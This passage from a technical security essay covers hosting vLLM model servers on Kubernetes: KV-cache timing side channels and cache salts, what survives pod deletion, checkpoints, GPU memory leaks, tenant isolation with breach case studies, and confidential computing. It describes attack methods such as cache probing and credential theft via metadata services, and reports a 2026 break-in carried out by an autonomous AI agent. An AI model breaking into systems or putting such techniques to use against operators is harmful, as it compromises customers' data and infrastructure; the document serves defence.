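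Other defences respond only to suspicious behaviour. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) records which user first sent each piece of text and isolates reuse that looks like probing. It reports up to 70% more reuse than separating users completely, but Sun and Xiao found that its ownership records gave the attacker another signal, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. *Mirage* blurs response times once it detects probing. Sun and Xiao argue that an attacker can avoid detection by imitating honest customers who send batches of long documents with one-word answers.

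Large services may be easier to protect, according to a second paper by the same researchers, *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026). They sent very long prompts to the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services and checked whether their other, unrelated requests slowed down. They found no effect beyond measurement noise, probably because each service spreads its load over many machines. On such a service, it may be enough to delay only the request that reuses another customer's text. Isonomy estimates when the answer would have been ready without the cache and holds it until then. On eight vLLM servers, it kept the attacker's advantage to at most 0.07 and retained 98.4% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing.

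A few vLLM pods on a company's own cluster are more like the single server in *Where the Savings Go* than like Anthropic's or OpenAI's systems. The company should not rely on delays unless its own tests show that customers cannot detect each other's load. Sun and Xiao advise separating the caches of customers who do not trust each other.

### Cache salts and their cost

vLLM can do this with a cache salt, a piece of text that the server adds when it computes the hash of a prompt's first block. Because each hash depends on the one before, a different salt changes every hash in the prompt. Two customers with different salts can send identical text and never reuse each other's blocks, while each customer's own conversations still benefit from the cache.

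vLLM's documentation describes this as protection without a loss of performance, but the cost depends on how much text customers have in common. Suppose 40 customers use an assistant with the same 2,000-token system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every request. Each customer sends ten separate questions of 500 tokens to one server, which has room to keep everything in its cache.

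| Cache sharing | Copies of the system prompt | Prompt tokens the GPU must process | Share of prompt text reused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cache for everyone | 1 | 202,000 | 80% |
| A salt for each customer | 40 | 280,000 | 72% |
| A salt for each request | 400 | 1,000,000 | 0% |

With a salt for each customer, the GPU processes 39% more prompt tokens than with full sharing, but still far fewer than without reuse. For the 80-layer model, storing 40 copies of the system prompt also takes about 26 GB of memory instead of 0.7 GB. If each customer sent only one question, the GPU would process 100,000 tokens instead of 22,000, so salts add a lot of computation for a service with many occasional users. In the *Isonomy* tests, which used more varied traffic, separating accounts kept 94.5% of the throughput of full sharing.

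*Governing the KV Cache* proposes adding the salt after the common system prompt instead of at the start, and estimates that this keeps 93% of the cache's benefit. This is safe only if the shared prompt contains nothing private. A cache hit on that prompt still shows that someone used the assistant recently, but an attacker learns very little from that if all customers use the same company-written prompt. vLLM's built-in salt applies from the first block, so an operator would have to change the server to add it after the system prompt.

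The salt is a field in the request. A customer who could choose it might enter another customer's salt and test guesses as before, so the gateway should remove any value the customer sent and insert its own. A good choice is a keyed hash of the customer's identity, which nobody can compute without the gateway's secret. If the gateway gives one salt to a reseller's whole account, the reseller's users share a cache, as OpenRouter's did. Some hosted services leave the salt to the customer. According to Weights & Biases' *Prefix caching*, the company's service reuses caches automatically, so a customer who wants isolation has to send a salt.

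The picker also has to include the salt in its hashes. Otherwise it may send a customer's request to a pod that cached the same text under someone else's salt, and the request can't reuse it. Dynamo's router has included the salt since version 1.4.0, and a shared cache store needs the same change.

Salts do not divide the cache's memory, so a customer who sends many long prompts can still push everyone else's text out. The other customers then wait while the server reprocesses their conversations. To prevent this, the gateway has to limit how many prompt tokens each customer can send.

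## What survives when a pod is deleted

Deleting a model server's pod destroys its processes and everything in its memory, including the KV cache, so operators often do it after a suspected break-in. This works well for programs that keep nothing on disk. But a new model server loads many gigabytes of files that existed before it started, and the intruder may have changed any of them.

### What the replacement inherits

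Suppose an intruder exploits a bug in vLLM to take over a server in the `models` namespace. Deleting the pod ends the intruder's programs and discards any changes to the container's own files or to the weights in GPU memory. It also removes the pod's `emptyDir` volumes, which are scratch directories that the kubelet creates for a single pod. Those volumes would survive a container restart.

The new pod runs the same version of vLLM, so the intruder can return through the same bug until the company fixes it. It also gets the same Hugging Face token, and a stolen copy of that token keeps working until someone revokes it. Several kinds of data outlast the pod as well:

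| What remains | Where it is | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, and any model code and adapters stored with them | A storage volume | Every pod that mounts the volume with write access, and the storage system's administrators |
| vLLM's compiled-code cache | The volume, if the operator moved the cache there | Every pod that mounts the volume with write access |
| Files in a directory of the node | The node's disk | Every pod that mounts the directory with write access, and a superuser on the node |
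| Container images, and weights packaged as images | The node's disk, after the first download | A superuser on the node |
| Logs that the cluster copies to a central store | The store | The server can add false entries, and the store's administrators can alter or delete any |
| Checkpoints of running containers | The node's disk | A superuser on the node |

If the server can write to its weights volume, as in vLLM's tutorial, the harm an intruder can do by changing the files depends partly on their format. Safetensors files hold only numbers and their labels, so tampering with them can change the model's answers but cannot run a program. Older weight files use pickle, which can run code when loaded. With `--trust-remote-code`, the volume may also hold Python files that the next server will run.

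### Caches that contain code

When vLLM starts, it compiles parts of the model into faster code and saves the results to shorten later starts. By default, it keeps them under `~/.cache/vllm`, along with tuning results for GPU routines and downloaded files such as tokenizer data. An operator can move this directory by setting `VLLM_CACHE_ROOT`. An optional cache stores images and other media that vLLM downloads for requests, so customers' pictures can also outlast the pod.

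vLLM assumes that only trusted programs can write to these directories. It does not check the files for tampering, and some are in formats that can run code when the server loads them. Anyone who can write to the cache may therefore be able to crash the server or take it over.

In the default location, the cache is among the container's own files, so deleting the pod deletes it. Operators who want faster restarts may put it on a volume that all replicas share. A break-in can then outlive the pod and spread:

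1. The intruder takes over one replica and alters a file in the shared cache.
2. An engineer notices the break-in and deletes the pod.
3. The replacement loads the altered file and runs the intruder's code.
4. Other replicas do the same when they next restart, even on nodes that the intruder never reached.

vLLM recommends file permissions that let only the server's own user read and write the cache. These keep out other users but not the intruder, who already runs as the server's user. Kubernetes is adding some restrictions on volumes, but they help only a little. Palark's *Kubernetes 1.37*, an overview written before the release, describes a planned alpha option that stops a container from executing programs stored on a volume. Python could still read a tampered script or cached object from the same volume and act on it.

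It is safer to build the cache in a trusted pipeline and give the servers a read-only copy. The operator first needs to test that vLLM works with a cache it cannot write to. Alternatively, each pod can keep its cache in an `emptyDir` volume and compile for itself, which makes every start slower. After a suspected break-in, engineers need to delete any writable shared cache along with the pod, and restart every replica that may have loaded it.

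### Weights that a server cannot change

The kubelet can mount files straight from a container registry as a volume, a feature that has been stable since v1.36. The files have to be in the format of the Open Container Initiative (OCI), the standard for container images. Kubernetes lists models among the uses for this feature. A pod specification can request the weights like this:

```yaml
volumes:
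- name: weights
  image:
    reference: registry.example.com/chat-model@sha256:9c1e...  # 64 digits in full
    pullPolicy: IfNotPresent
```

The volume is read-only, so an intruder in the server cannot change the weights for the next pod. The digest after the `@` also protects the weights during download. It is a hash of the manifest, a short list containing the hash of each file archive in the package. The container runtime checks what it downloads against these hashes, so changing a single weight in the registry makes the download fail.

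The runtime normally makes this comparison when it downloads the package, not each time it mounts the volume. Anyone with root access to the node can change the unpacked weights afterwards, and the next pod on that node will load the changed version. If the intruder may have escaped from the container, the company has to rebuild the node as well as replace the pod.

A digest fixes which weights the server loads, but it does not show who approved them. The thief with the stolen pipeline token could upload different weights and put their digest in the pod specification. To address this, the team that releases a model can sign its digest with a private key, and a checker can verify the signature with the matching public key before the server starts. An admission webhook can verify signatures this way for weights in a registry.

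The company needs both a signature and a fixed digest, because an old signature remains valid. Without the digest, an attacker could bring back a model that the team signed and later withdrew. A signature also does not show that the model was sound when the team signed it, so it does not protect against tampering during training.

For weights on an ordinary volume, a small program can run before vLLM and check every file against a signed list of hashes. It has to read all the weights, which could double the loading time of a large model. The result is reliable only if nobody can write to the volume between the check and the loading.

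### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a running program's state that lets the program resume later. On Linux, container runtimes usually make checkpoints with CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), a tool that freezes processes and writes their memory, open files and other state to disk.

Kubernetes (2022) introduced checkpoints of single containers to let investigators study a suspicious container without stopping it. An administrator requests a checkpoint from the kubelet, which writes the archive to `/var/lib/kubelet/checkpoints` on the node. According to CRIU's documentation, this feature has been on by default since Kubernetes v1.30. Under the original design, Kubernetes' *KEP-2008*, investigators restore the checkpoint outside Kubernetes.

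Checkpoints of whole pods arrived as an alpha feature in v1.37. Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* (2026), the design proposal, sets out this sequence:

1. A user creates a PodCheckpoint object that names a running pod in the same namespace.
2. The kubelet on that pod's node suspends its health checks, freezes its containers and has the container runtime write their state to the node's disk. The pod then continues.
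3. A user creates a new pod whose `restoreFrom` field names the checkpoint.
4. The API server checks that this user holds a separate `restore` permission and that the new pod's specification matches the old one. It restricts the new pod to the node that holds the archive.
5. The kubelet repeats the comparison, and the runtime recreates the processes from the archive.

The proposal's main purpose is to avoid slow starts, and it gives language-model servers as an example. But the alpha version does not cover GPUs or their memory, so it cannot yet restore a vLLM server that uses a GPU.

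NVIDIA's `cuda-checkpoint` tool, which is separate from Kubernetes' own checkpoint feature, copies a program's GPU memory into ordinary memory, where CRIU can save it. The resulting snapshot contains the model's weights and, if the server has been answering requests, customers' text and the KV cache.

#### Who can read a checkpoint

The kubelet's older checkpoint interface requires privileged access to the node. With the new objects, an ordinary user with the right permission can trigger a copy of a pod's entire memory. Reading a PodCheckpoint object reveals only the pod's specification and the location of the archive. A user with the `restore` permission, however, can create a running copy of the pod and look through its memory if they can also open a shell in it. An existing RBAC rule with wildcards may already grant all these permissions.

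A superuser on the node can read the archives directly. Kubernetes does not encrypt them, and the alpha version has no built-in limit on how long it keeps finished ones. Customers' prompts can therefore remain on the node's disk long after someone has deleted the pod.

Prompts stay in a server's memory after their requests finish. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) studied model servers for consumer machines, with part of the model running on a GPU. It reports that nine of sixteen marked pieces of prompt text were in the computer's ordinary memory immediately after one request, and that all sixteen were recoverable after two more. vLLM is different software, but it also handles prompt text in ordinary memory, so a checkpoint of a busy server probably contains text from finished requests.

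#### What a restored pod brings back

A restored program continues with the passwords, keys and environment variables it had when the kubelet checkpointed it. If the company has since replaced its Hugging Face token, the restored server still uses the old one. Its service-account token may also have expired, so Kubernetes recommends turning off the automatic token for such pods and having the program fetch a new one after the restore. A checkpoint taken after a break-in is the most dangerous, because restoring it also resumes any program the intruder had left running.

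Restored pods can also repeat random numbers. Many programs keep a generator in memory that derives each number from the last, so two pods restored from one checkpoint can produce the same "random" sequence. This does little harm when a model is choosing the words of an answer, but it is serious for encryption, where two copies that use the same key and the same supposedly unique numbers can expose the messages. The design does not support restoring one checkpoint into several replicas, and it leaves for later work a general way to warn programs that they are copies. gVisor already has such a warning in the form of a special file that a program can read to find out when a restore has finished.

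Operators can avoid most of these problems by taking the checkpoint after the server has loaded its weights but before it receives credentials or customer requests. After each restore, the server fetches its credentials and reseeds its random-number generators.

### Data left in GPU memory

Pods that use the same GPU one after another also depend on its memory being cleared in between. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) showed that NVIDIA's driver did not do this. Its experiments ran one program that stored data on the GPU, then a second that read newly allocated memory without writing to it first. When the second program requested exactly as much memory as the first had released, it got all of the first program's data.

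NVIDIA's driver now overwrites released GPU memory with zeros. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) recorded the driver's commands to trace how it does this. The driver divides the memory into chunks, has the GPU clear each one and waits for a signal that the last chunk is finished. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, which protects data on the GPU from the host, a security processor on the chip does the clearing and checks a signature on each command. The host can therefore see the commands but cannot change them undetected.

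A developer's timings on an NVIDIA A10 fit this account. In the forum thread *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, the developer reports that allocating 16 GB normally took 20 to 30 milliseconds, but more than ten times as long immediately after freeing the same amount.

#### LeftoverLocals

GPUs also have small, fast memories next to their processors, called local memory. *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed that some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs. Tests on 11 devices from seven manufacturers found the flaw, CVE-2023-4969, in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google found it in some Imagination GPUs too. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not affected, and Trail of Bits saw only zeros on the NVIDIA and Intel GPUs it tested.

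To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to run a program on the same GPU while the victim's model was working. Running the two in separate containers did not prevent the attack. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attacker could read about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a piece of the victim's work. That added up to about 181 MB per query for a model with seven billion weights and about 33 layers.

That was enough to reconstruct the model's answers, with occasional missing or wrong words. The last step in producing a token combines a list of numbers, only about 4 KB long, with weights that anyone can download if the model is public. Trail of Bits captured the list and repeated the step. The attack would be harder against a private model because the attacker would not have those weights.

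AMD responded with a new operating mode that stops different processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears the GPU's registers between processes, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*. The mode requires version 6.2.4 of ROCm, AMD's GPU software, on data-centre GPUs such as the MI300X, and version 6.3.1 on the MI210 and MI250. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* recommends the same mode for a second flaw of this kind.

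The mode is off until an administrator turns it on. According to the Linux kernel's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, the setting applies to each GPU partition separately. It also lasts only as long as the kernel is running, so the company needs a tool to reapply it after every node restart. Neither pod specifications nor admission policies check it. Pods that share an AMD GPU run somewhat slower in this mode because their work has to take turns.

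Resetting the whole GPU clears more than the driver does when a program releases memory. For example, turning confidential mode on or off on an NVIDIA H100 requires a reset that clears the GPU's memory, its registers and the small memories on the chip. Neither method separates two customers of the same vLLM server, which reserves most of the GPU's memory at startup and reuses it for all customers without returning it to the driver.

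### The cost of a clean start

Reading 14 GB of Mistral-7B weights at 2 GB per second takes seven seconds. Reading 1 TB at the same speed takes 500 seconds, not counting the time to find a node, download vLLM's image and compile. A model that size needs at least eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, so each start uses more than an hour of GPU time before the model can answer a prompt.

This makes patching slow. Suppose the company runs 20 replicas of such a model on 20 machines and has to install a fix for a kernel flaw such as PwnEscape, which means restarting every machine:

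| How the company restarts them | Time spent reading weights | Capacity lost meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 2 hours 47 minutes | 5% |
| Four at a time, each still reading at 2 GB per second | 42 minutes | 20% |
| Four at a time, sharing 2 GB per second between them | 2 hours 47 minutes | 20% |

A company with little spare capacity will be tempted to postpone the update, which leaves the flaw unpatched for longer. Faster storage helps more than restarting many machines at once. A copy of the weights on the node's own fast disk might load in 100 seconds, at 10 GB per second.

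Kubernetes can also remove a pod automatically, for example when a node runs short of disk space or a higher-priority pod needs the GPUs. Each removal then causes another slow start elsewhere. The checkpoint working group that Kubernetes (2026) announced in January wants to preserve the state of pods removed this way. Attackers can also exploit slow starts. If a requester finds a prompt that crashes vLLM, sending it once every eight minutes may be enough to keep a replica out of service.

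The cost is highest for models that few people use. In v1.37, the Kubernetes autoscaler can by default reduce an idle Deployment to zero pods, provided the operator allows it and the autoscaler measures demand from something outside the pods, such as queue length. Kubernetes suggests this for GPU workloads. Scaling to zero frees the GPUs and clears the server's memory, but the next customer has to wait for a full start. An operator who wants low cost and short waits therefore has a strong reason to keep shared caches, copies of the weights on each node, and memory snapshots. Of these, read-only weights with a fixed digest add the least risk, since an intruder in the server cannot alter them.

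### What deletion does to the evidence

An engineer who deletes a compromised pod also deletes the best record of the break-in. Deletion destroys the intruder's programs, which existed only in memory or in the container's own files, and the kubelet then removes the container's logs from the node. The Kubernetes audit log does not show what happened inside the pod. As a result, the company may be unable to tell whether the intruder copied the weights or which customers' prompts they read.

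Engineers can preserve the evidence by isolating the pod before they delete it:

1. Cut off its network access, including connections that are already open. Some network plugins apply a new policy only to new connections.
2. Change the pod's labels so that the Service and the ReplicaSet no longer select it. The Service stops sending it customers, and the ReplicaSet starts a replacement if GPUs are free.
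3. Mark the node so that the scheduler puts no new pods on it.
4. Ask the kubelet for a checkpoint of the container. CRIU may not be able to save a process that is using a GPU, so the company needs to test this with its own model server before an emergency.
5. Take a snapshot of the pod's volumes. Since v1.36, a stable feature can capture several volumes at the same moment.
6. Copy the logs, checkpoint and snapshots to storage outside the cluster.
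7. Delete the pod, clear any shared caches and replace every credential the pod held.

The replacement in step 2 should not use the old volumes until someone has checked them, because it could load files that the intruder changed. The isolated server also holds its GPUs until step 7, and if no others are free, the engineers have to choose between losing capacity and losing evidence. The checkpoint contains the same prompts and credentials that the intruder could read, so the company has to restrict access to it as tightly as access to the weights.

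## How much of a cluster tenants can share

An engineer who finds an intruder in one pod must also work out which other tenants the intruder could have reached, which depends on what the tenants share. Suppose the company hosts models for 12 tenants, each with three single-GPU vLLM replicas. Each tenant has its own model servers, so a requester cannot use one tenant's server to probe another's KV cache. The tenants may still share machines, a control plane, a network and helper services such as a gateway or an image registry.

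### Four arrangements

The cheapest arrangement gives each tenant a namespace in one cluster. All tenants use the same API server and machines, and RBAC, network policies and quotas keep them apart. A quota of four GPUs per tenant, for example, leaves room for three replicas and the extra pod that a rolling update needs. But according to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, webhooks, storage classes and the definitions of custom object types belong to no namespace, so all 12 tenants have to accept the same version of, say, KServe's objects. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* warns that a tenant who can list namespaces sees all of them, which reveals the company's customers if the namespaces are named after them.

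A virtual cluster gives each tenant its own API server, database and controllers, which run as pods in a shared host cluster. The tenant can be an administrator of its virtual cluster and install any object types or webhooks. In common designs, a program called a syncer copies the tenant's pods into a namespace of the host cluster, whose kubelets start them, so containers from different tenants can still share a Linux kernel. A tenant can delete the admission rules in its own virtual cluster, so the rules that protect other tenants have to be in the host cluster. The host also needs network policies, because pods on a shared network may be able to connect directly by IP address.

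With dedicated machines, the tenants share a control plane but each machine runs only one tenant's pods. AWS describes three parts to this:

- a node affinity rule, which keeps the tenant's pods on its own machines;
- a taint, a mark on those machines that keeps out pods without a matching toleration;
- an admission policy that adds the affinity rule and the toleration to every pod in the tenant's namespace.

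The admission policy also has to reject pods that name a node directly, because the usual kind of taint does not stop them. AWS recommends that the affinity rule use node labels whose prefix prevents a kubelet from changing them, so an attacker who takes over a node cannot relabel it to attract another tenant's model server.

Finally, each tenant can have its own cluster, with its own control plane and machines.

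| Arrangement | Supplier or intruder in one tenant's pod | Hostile administrator | What one flaw exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Namespace per tenant | Stopped only by container isolation and the namespace's rules | Reaches all 12 tenants | Kernel: every tenant on the machine. API server or shared controller: all 12 |
| Virtual cluster | Has a separate API but shares a kernel with other tenants | A tenant's administrator reaches one tenant, the host cluster's reaches all 12 | Kernel: every tenant on the machine. One tenant's API server: that tenant |
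| Dedicated machines | Stopped at the machine, unless credentials found there work elsewhere | Reaches all 12 tenants | Kernel: one tenant. API server or shared controller: all 12 |
| Cluster per tenant | Stopped at the cluster, unless clusters share credentials or services | Reaches one tenant, or all 12 if the same people run every cluster | Usually one tenant |

A runtime that puts each pod in its own virtual machine narrows the gap in the first two rows, because tenants no longer share a kernel.

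### Soft and hard tenancy

People who run shared clusters often call weaker separation "soft" tenancy and stronger separation "hard". The Kubernetes documentation describes these terms as confusing and treats isolation as a spectrum, with each company choosing techniques to suit its tenants. It distinguishes teams within one organisation, who often use the API themselves and need their programs to communicate, from customers of a software service, who have no direct access to the cluster. It recommends sandboxing for untrusted code and, in extreme cases, a separate cluster for each tenant, possibly on separate hardware.

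AWS takes the firmer view that "the cluster is the only construct that provides a strong security boundary." It reasons that an attacker who takes over a node can read the secrets and volumes mounted there and pose as the kubelet to move further. This argument supports separate nodes as much as separate clusters. Kubernetes now limits a kubelet to its own node and pods, so the better reason for separate clusters is that tenants in one cluster share other components, such as monitoring agents with powerful tokens and controllers that work in every namespace.

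AWS does not advise giving every tenant its own cluster. It considers namespaces suitable for employees and contractors, whom it calls semi-trusted, and thinks ordinary container isolation may be enough for them. Sharing a cluster also has security advantages, because the company can apply a fix or tighten a policy once and engineers have one audit log to watch. But trusting a team means trusting its software as well as its people. If an intruder takes over a colleague's model server, the other teams on the cluster face an attacker with that colleague's access.

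Lehawany and Nobis (2026), of the German security firm ERNW, report in *Breaking Multi-Tenancy in Kubernetes Over and Over* that they found isolation weaknesses in customers' clusters that followed industry best practices. They consider RBAC, network policies and Pod Security levels necessary but insufficient, because the remaining weaknesses come from the extra software that tenants share. Their sample consists of clients who hired security analysts, so their findings don't establish how common the problem is, but the cases below fit their explanation.

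### Hugging Face's inference service, 2024

Hugging Face runs models for its users as well as distributing them. Researchers at Wiz uploaded an altered copy of a small public model in the pickle format, and their code ran when the platform loaded it. They now had a supplier's position: a pod in a shared cluster on Amazon's hosted Kubernetes. They then went further in three steps:

1. The pod could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which hands each machine its credentials.
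2. With those credentials, the researchers obtained a Kubernetes token for the machine's own identity.
3. With that token, they listed the cluster's pods and read secrets.

The boundary between the pod and its machine's identity failed, and crossing it required no kernel flaw. Wiz found that the secrets allowed movement within the cluster and could have led to other customers' models. Dedicated machines would probably have reduced the number of secrets within reach, but they would not have changed the machine's cloud role, which could also list other machines in the company's account. Separate clusters in that account would have had the same weakness. Wiz recommended a setting that stops the metadata service's replies from reaching the machine's pods.

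The researchers also tested Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small applications. Running applications were well isolated, but the process that built their container images was less so. During a build, the researchers' code could connect to an internal image registry that served other customers and overwrite their images. None of the four arrangements protects against this if every tenant's machines download from the same registry. Wiz advised requiring authentication even inside the company's network.

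Hugging Face reported that it had resolved all the issues and strengthened the separation between the areas where models run. It had considered banning pickle files but kept them, with scanning and warnings, because many users still relied on them. Since these files can run code, isolating the models remained essential.

### SAP AI Core, 2024

SAP AI Core lets customers train and run models on infrastructure that SAP manages. For *SAPwned*, Wiz's researchers started as ordinary customers with a training job running in a pod. A proxy in the same pod blocked nearly all network traffic, and SAP's admission rules rejected dangerous settings such as running as root.

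The rules missed two settings. One let the customer's container see the proxy's processes, which exposed the proxy's access token. The other let it run under the proxy's own user ID, and the traffic restrictions exempted that user. The researchers could then connect to SAP's internal services:

| Service | What was missing | What the researchers could reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log store | It returned its configuration to any caller | Cloud keys, and with them logs from customers' pods |
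| Six shared file systems | Authentication | Code and training data, in folders sorted by customer |
| Tiller, the server part of version 2 of Helm, a program that installs software on Kubernetes | Authentication | Credentials for image registries, then administrator rights over the cluster |

As cluster administrators, the researchers could read the credentials that customers had stored for their accounts with other cloud services. A single weakness in the admission rules exposed all the tenants' secrets because the services behind the proxy trusted any program that could reach them.

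A virtual cluster or dedicated machines would not have helped while those internal services accepted requests from every pod on the network. Giving each tenant a separate cluster would have helped only if each tenant also had its own log store, file system and installer. Wiz concluded that hardening the internal services could have reduced a full takeover to a minor incident.

Wiz reported the findings on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the affected secrets in February, but the researchers used two new flaws to get around the fix within two weeks. SAP completed the repairs on 15 May. Wiz says the research compromised no customer data.

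### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Lehawany and Nobis found a similar problem in Kubeflow, an open-source machine-learning platform that gives each user profile a namespace. All profiles share one gateway managed by Istio, software that controls traffic between the services in a cluster. Kubeflow's contributor role let users create Istio routing objects in their own namespaces that could change routes on the shared gateway. In a February 2025 test on version 1.9.1, the researchers diverted some of the dashboard's traffic to their own pod and collected other users' login tokens.

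An attacker needed only a contributor's account in any one namespace. Where Kubeflow creates profiles automatically, anyone who can log in has such an account. OSV's *CVE-2026-47237* lists 26.03-rc.1 as the fixed version. That release removes the permission to edit Istio objects. In August 2026, the Kubeflow project was still working on a related weakness that an attacker can exploit only by persuading the victim to open a link.

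The underlying behaviour in Istio remains, and the maintainers call it expected (Istio, 2026). Each routing object belongs to a namespace but affects traffic across the whole mesh, the set of services that Istio connects. The maintainers chose this design before Kubernetes had RBAC for namespaces, and changing it would break existing installations. They advise extra safeguards for shared clusters and for a single mesh that spans several clusters. Giving each tenant a cluster and then joining the clusters in one mesh therefore brings back part of the problem.

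Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 break-in in which a malicious dataset exploited two flaws to run code on a worker that processes uploads. The intruder took control of the machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the attack, and its log contained more than 17,000 events. At the time of the disclosure, Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials but no tampering with public models. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

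Hugging Face did not publish how the intruder got from the worker to the machine, or which credentials opened the other clusters. But the case shows that separate clusters do not contain an intruder who finds credentials that work in more than one of them. Hugging Face closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its admission rules. It also changed its alerting so that serious signals reach an engineer within minutes on any day of the week.

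The dataset worker is an example of what Lehawany and Nobis call "unobvious" multi-tenancy. Kubernetes has no record of the people who upload datasets, so a cluster whose only Kubernetes users are the company's own engineers may still process input from thousands of strangers. The 12-tenant company may have similar programs, such as one that converts customers' weights to another format. These need the same isolation as the tenants' model servers.

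### A shared supercomputer in Bristol

Isambard-AI is a British national supercomputer for AI research at the University of Bristol. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues set aside some of its machines for a shared Kubernetes cluster, which they describe in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (2026). One purpose is to host models for users from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The cluster uses KubeRay, Ray and vLLM, and can split one model across several machines.

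The pods exchange data over RDMA, which ordinary network policies do not control. The Bristol team used a separate mechanism, adapted from earlier work by other researchers:

1. Each group of pods gets a number that identifies its private section of the network.
2. The network card adds the number to every packet, and the switches deliver a packet only to machines in the same section.
3. The node ties permission to use the number to a pod's Linux network namespace, which a program inside the container cannot change.

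In the team's tests, two containers with the same number could communicate until one number changed. A third container could not join even with the right identifiers, because it was in the wrong Linux network namespace. The team calls this a preliminary penetration test, so it does not rule out flaws in the modified driver that enforces the rule.

The isolation added no meaningful delay. Kubernetes itself added about 0.9 microseconds to small messages, but large transfers reached the network's full speed of 200 gigabits per second. Llama 3.1 405B, split across two machines with four GPUs each, produced about three times as many tokens per second as it did when set up by the supercomputing centre's standard instructions. Watson and colleagues believe they optimised their own setup by accident, so the comparison shows only that the isolation did not slow the model down.

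Isolation is weakest on the machines themselves. Pods that use the fast network have to mount libraries from the host, so their namespace has the `privileged` Pod Security level. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this undermines the cluster's isolation and suggest narrower admission policies. Until those are in place, anyone who can write pod specifications in that namespace can request control of the machine. Each isolated pod also takes one of a network card's three hardware slots, so at most three can share a card. The team considers the system a demonstration that needs more development before production use.

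For medical data and other sensitive research, the same project uses a stricter design with two clusters. One receives requests and stores approved container images, and the other does the computing and has no direct public connection.

### The cost of separate machines

The company's 12 tenants need 36 GPUs in total. On machines with eight GPUs each, sharing takes 5 machines and leaves 4 GPUs idle. Giving each tenant its own machine takes 12 machines and leaves 60 of their 96 GPUs idle. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the idle GPUs cost about $70,000 a year with sharing and $1.05 million with separate machines.

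The company can also choose how to place tenants on shared machines:

| Placement | Machines | Idle GPUs | Tenants on the fullest machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each tenant's replicas on three different machines | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Each tenant's replicas kept together where possible | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Two tenants per machine | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| One tenant per machine | 12 | 60 | 1 |
| One tenant per machine, with four-GPU machines | 12 | 12 | 1 |

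Spreading the replicas limits a machine failure to at most one of each tenant's three. But an attacker who escapes from a container is then on a machine shared by as many as eight tenants instead of three. Keeping each tenant's replicas together exposes fewer tenants to an escape, but one machine failure can take down all three replicas. A tenant with a single dedicated machine loses its whole service when that machine fails. To avoid that, the company would need two eight-GPU machines per tenant, or 24 machines with 156 idle GPUs.

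The bottom row shows how much the number of wasted GPUs depends on machine size. If the company can rent four-GPU machines, separating tenants wastes no more GPUs than placing two tenants on each eight-GPU machine. Running each pod in its own virtual machine, with a whole GPU passed through to it, gives every pod its own kernel on the original 5 machines. The tenants still depend on the same hypervisor and control plane.

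Giving each tenant its own cluster takes the same 12 machines as dedicated nodes, plus 12 control planes. Kubernetes releases about three versions a year, so a company that installs them all performs 36 cluster upgrades instead of three. AWS adds that clusters cannot share spare machines, so some run short while others have idle machines. In the shared cluster, the 4 idle GPUs are enough for four tenants to update their servers at once. But separate control planes prevent one overloaded API server from blocking changes for all 12 tenants.

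If two of the 12 tenants bring their own code or have especially valuable weights, the company can give each its own machine and let the other ten share four. That takes six machines and leaves 12 GPUs idle. Moving those two tenants to their own clusters would require two more control planes but no more GPU machines. This would add little security, however, if the new clusters used the same registry credentials and cloud role as the old one.

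## Protecting weights and prompts from the cluster's operators

Separate clusters keep tenants apart, but the people who run a cluster can usually read everything in it. An administrator can open a shell in a model server, read a node's memory as superuser, or change the policies meant to prevent this. Suppose the company with weights in `models` moves its model to a cluster run by another firm and wants to hide the weights and its customers' prompts from that firm's staff. Recent processors and GPUs can prevent the staff from reading either while the model is running. The staff still control where and when the server runs, but they never get the key that decrypts the weights.

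### Confidential virtual machines

Encrypting disks and network traffic protects the weights only until vLLM loads them into memory, where they must be unencrypted. An ordinary virtual machine does not hide its memory from the host.

In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and the hardware detects attempts to alter the memory or restore old contents. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. This protects the pod from the host, unlike an ordinary Kata sandbox, which is meant to protect the host.

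The company also needs evidence that its software is running in such a machine. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the firmware, kernel and other software being loaded. On request, the processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key whose certificate traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party can then check the report, a process called attestation.

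### GPUs in confidential mode

A confidential virtual machine does not by itself protect GPU memory, which holds the weights and the KV cache. For this reason, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, describes GPU protection as hard to avoid for large models.

In NVIDIA's confidential mode, available from the H100 onwards, the GPU blocks the host from its protected memory, and the driver encrypts data moving between the CPU and the GPU. On B200 machines, the GPUs also encrypt the traffic between them. Each GPU can sign its own attestation report, but its protection relies on a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, so a break in AMD's or Intel's protection can expose the GPU's data too.

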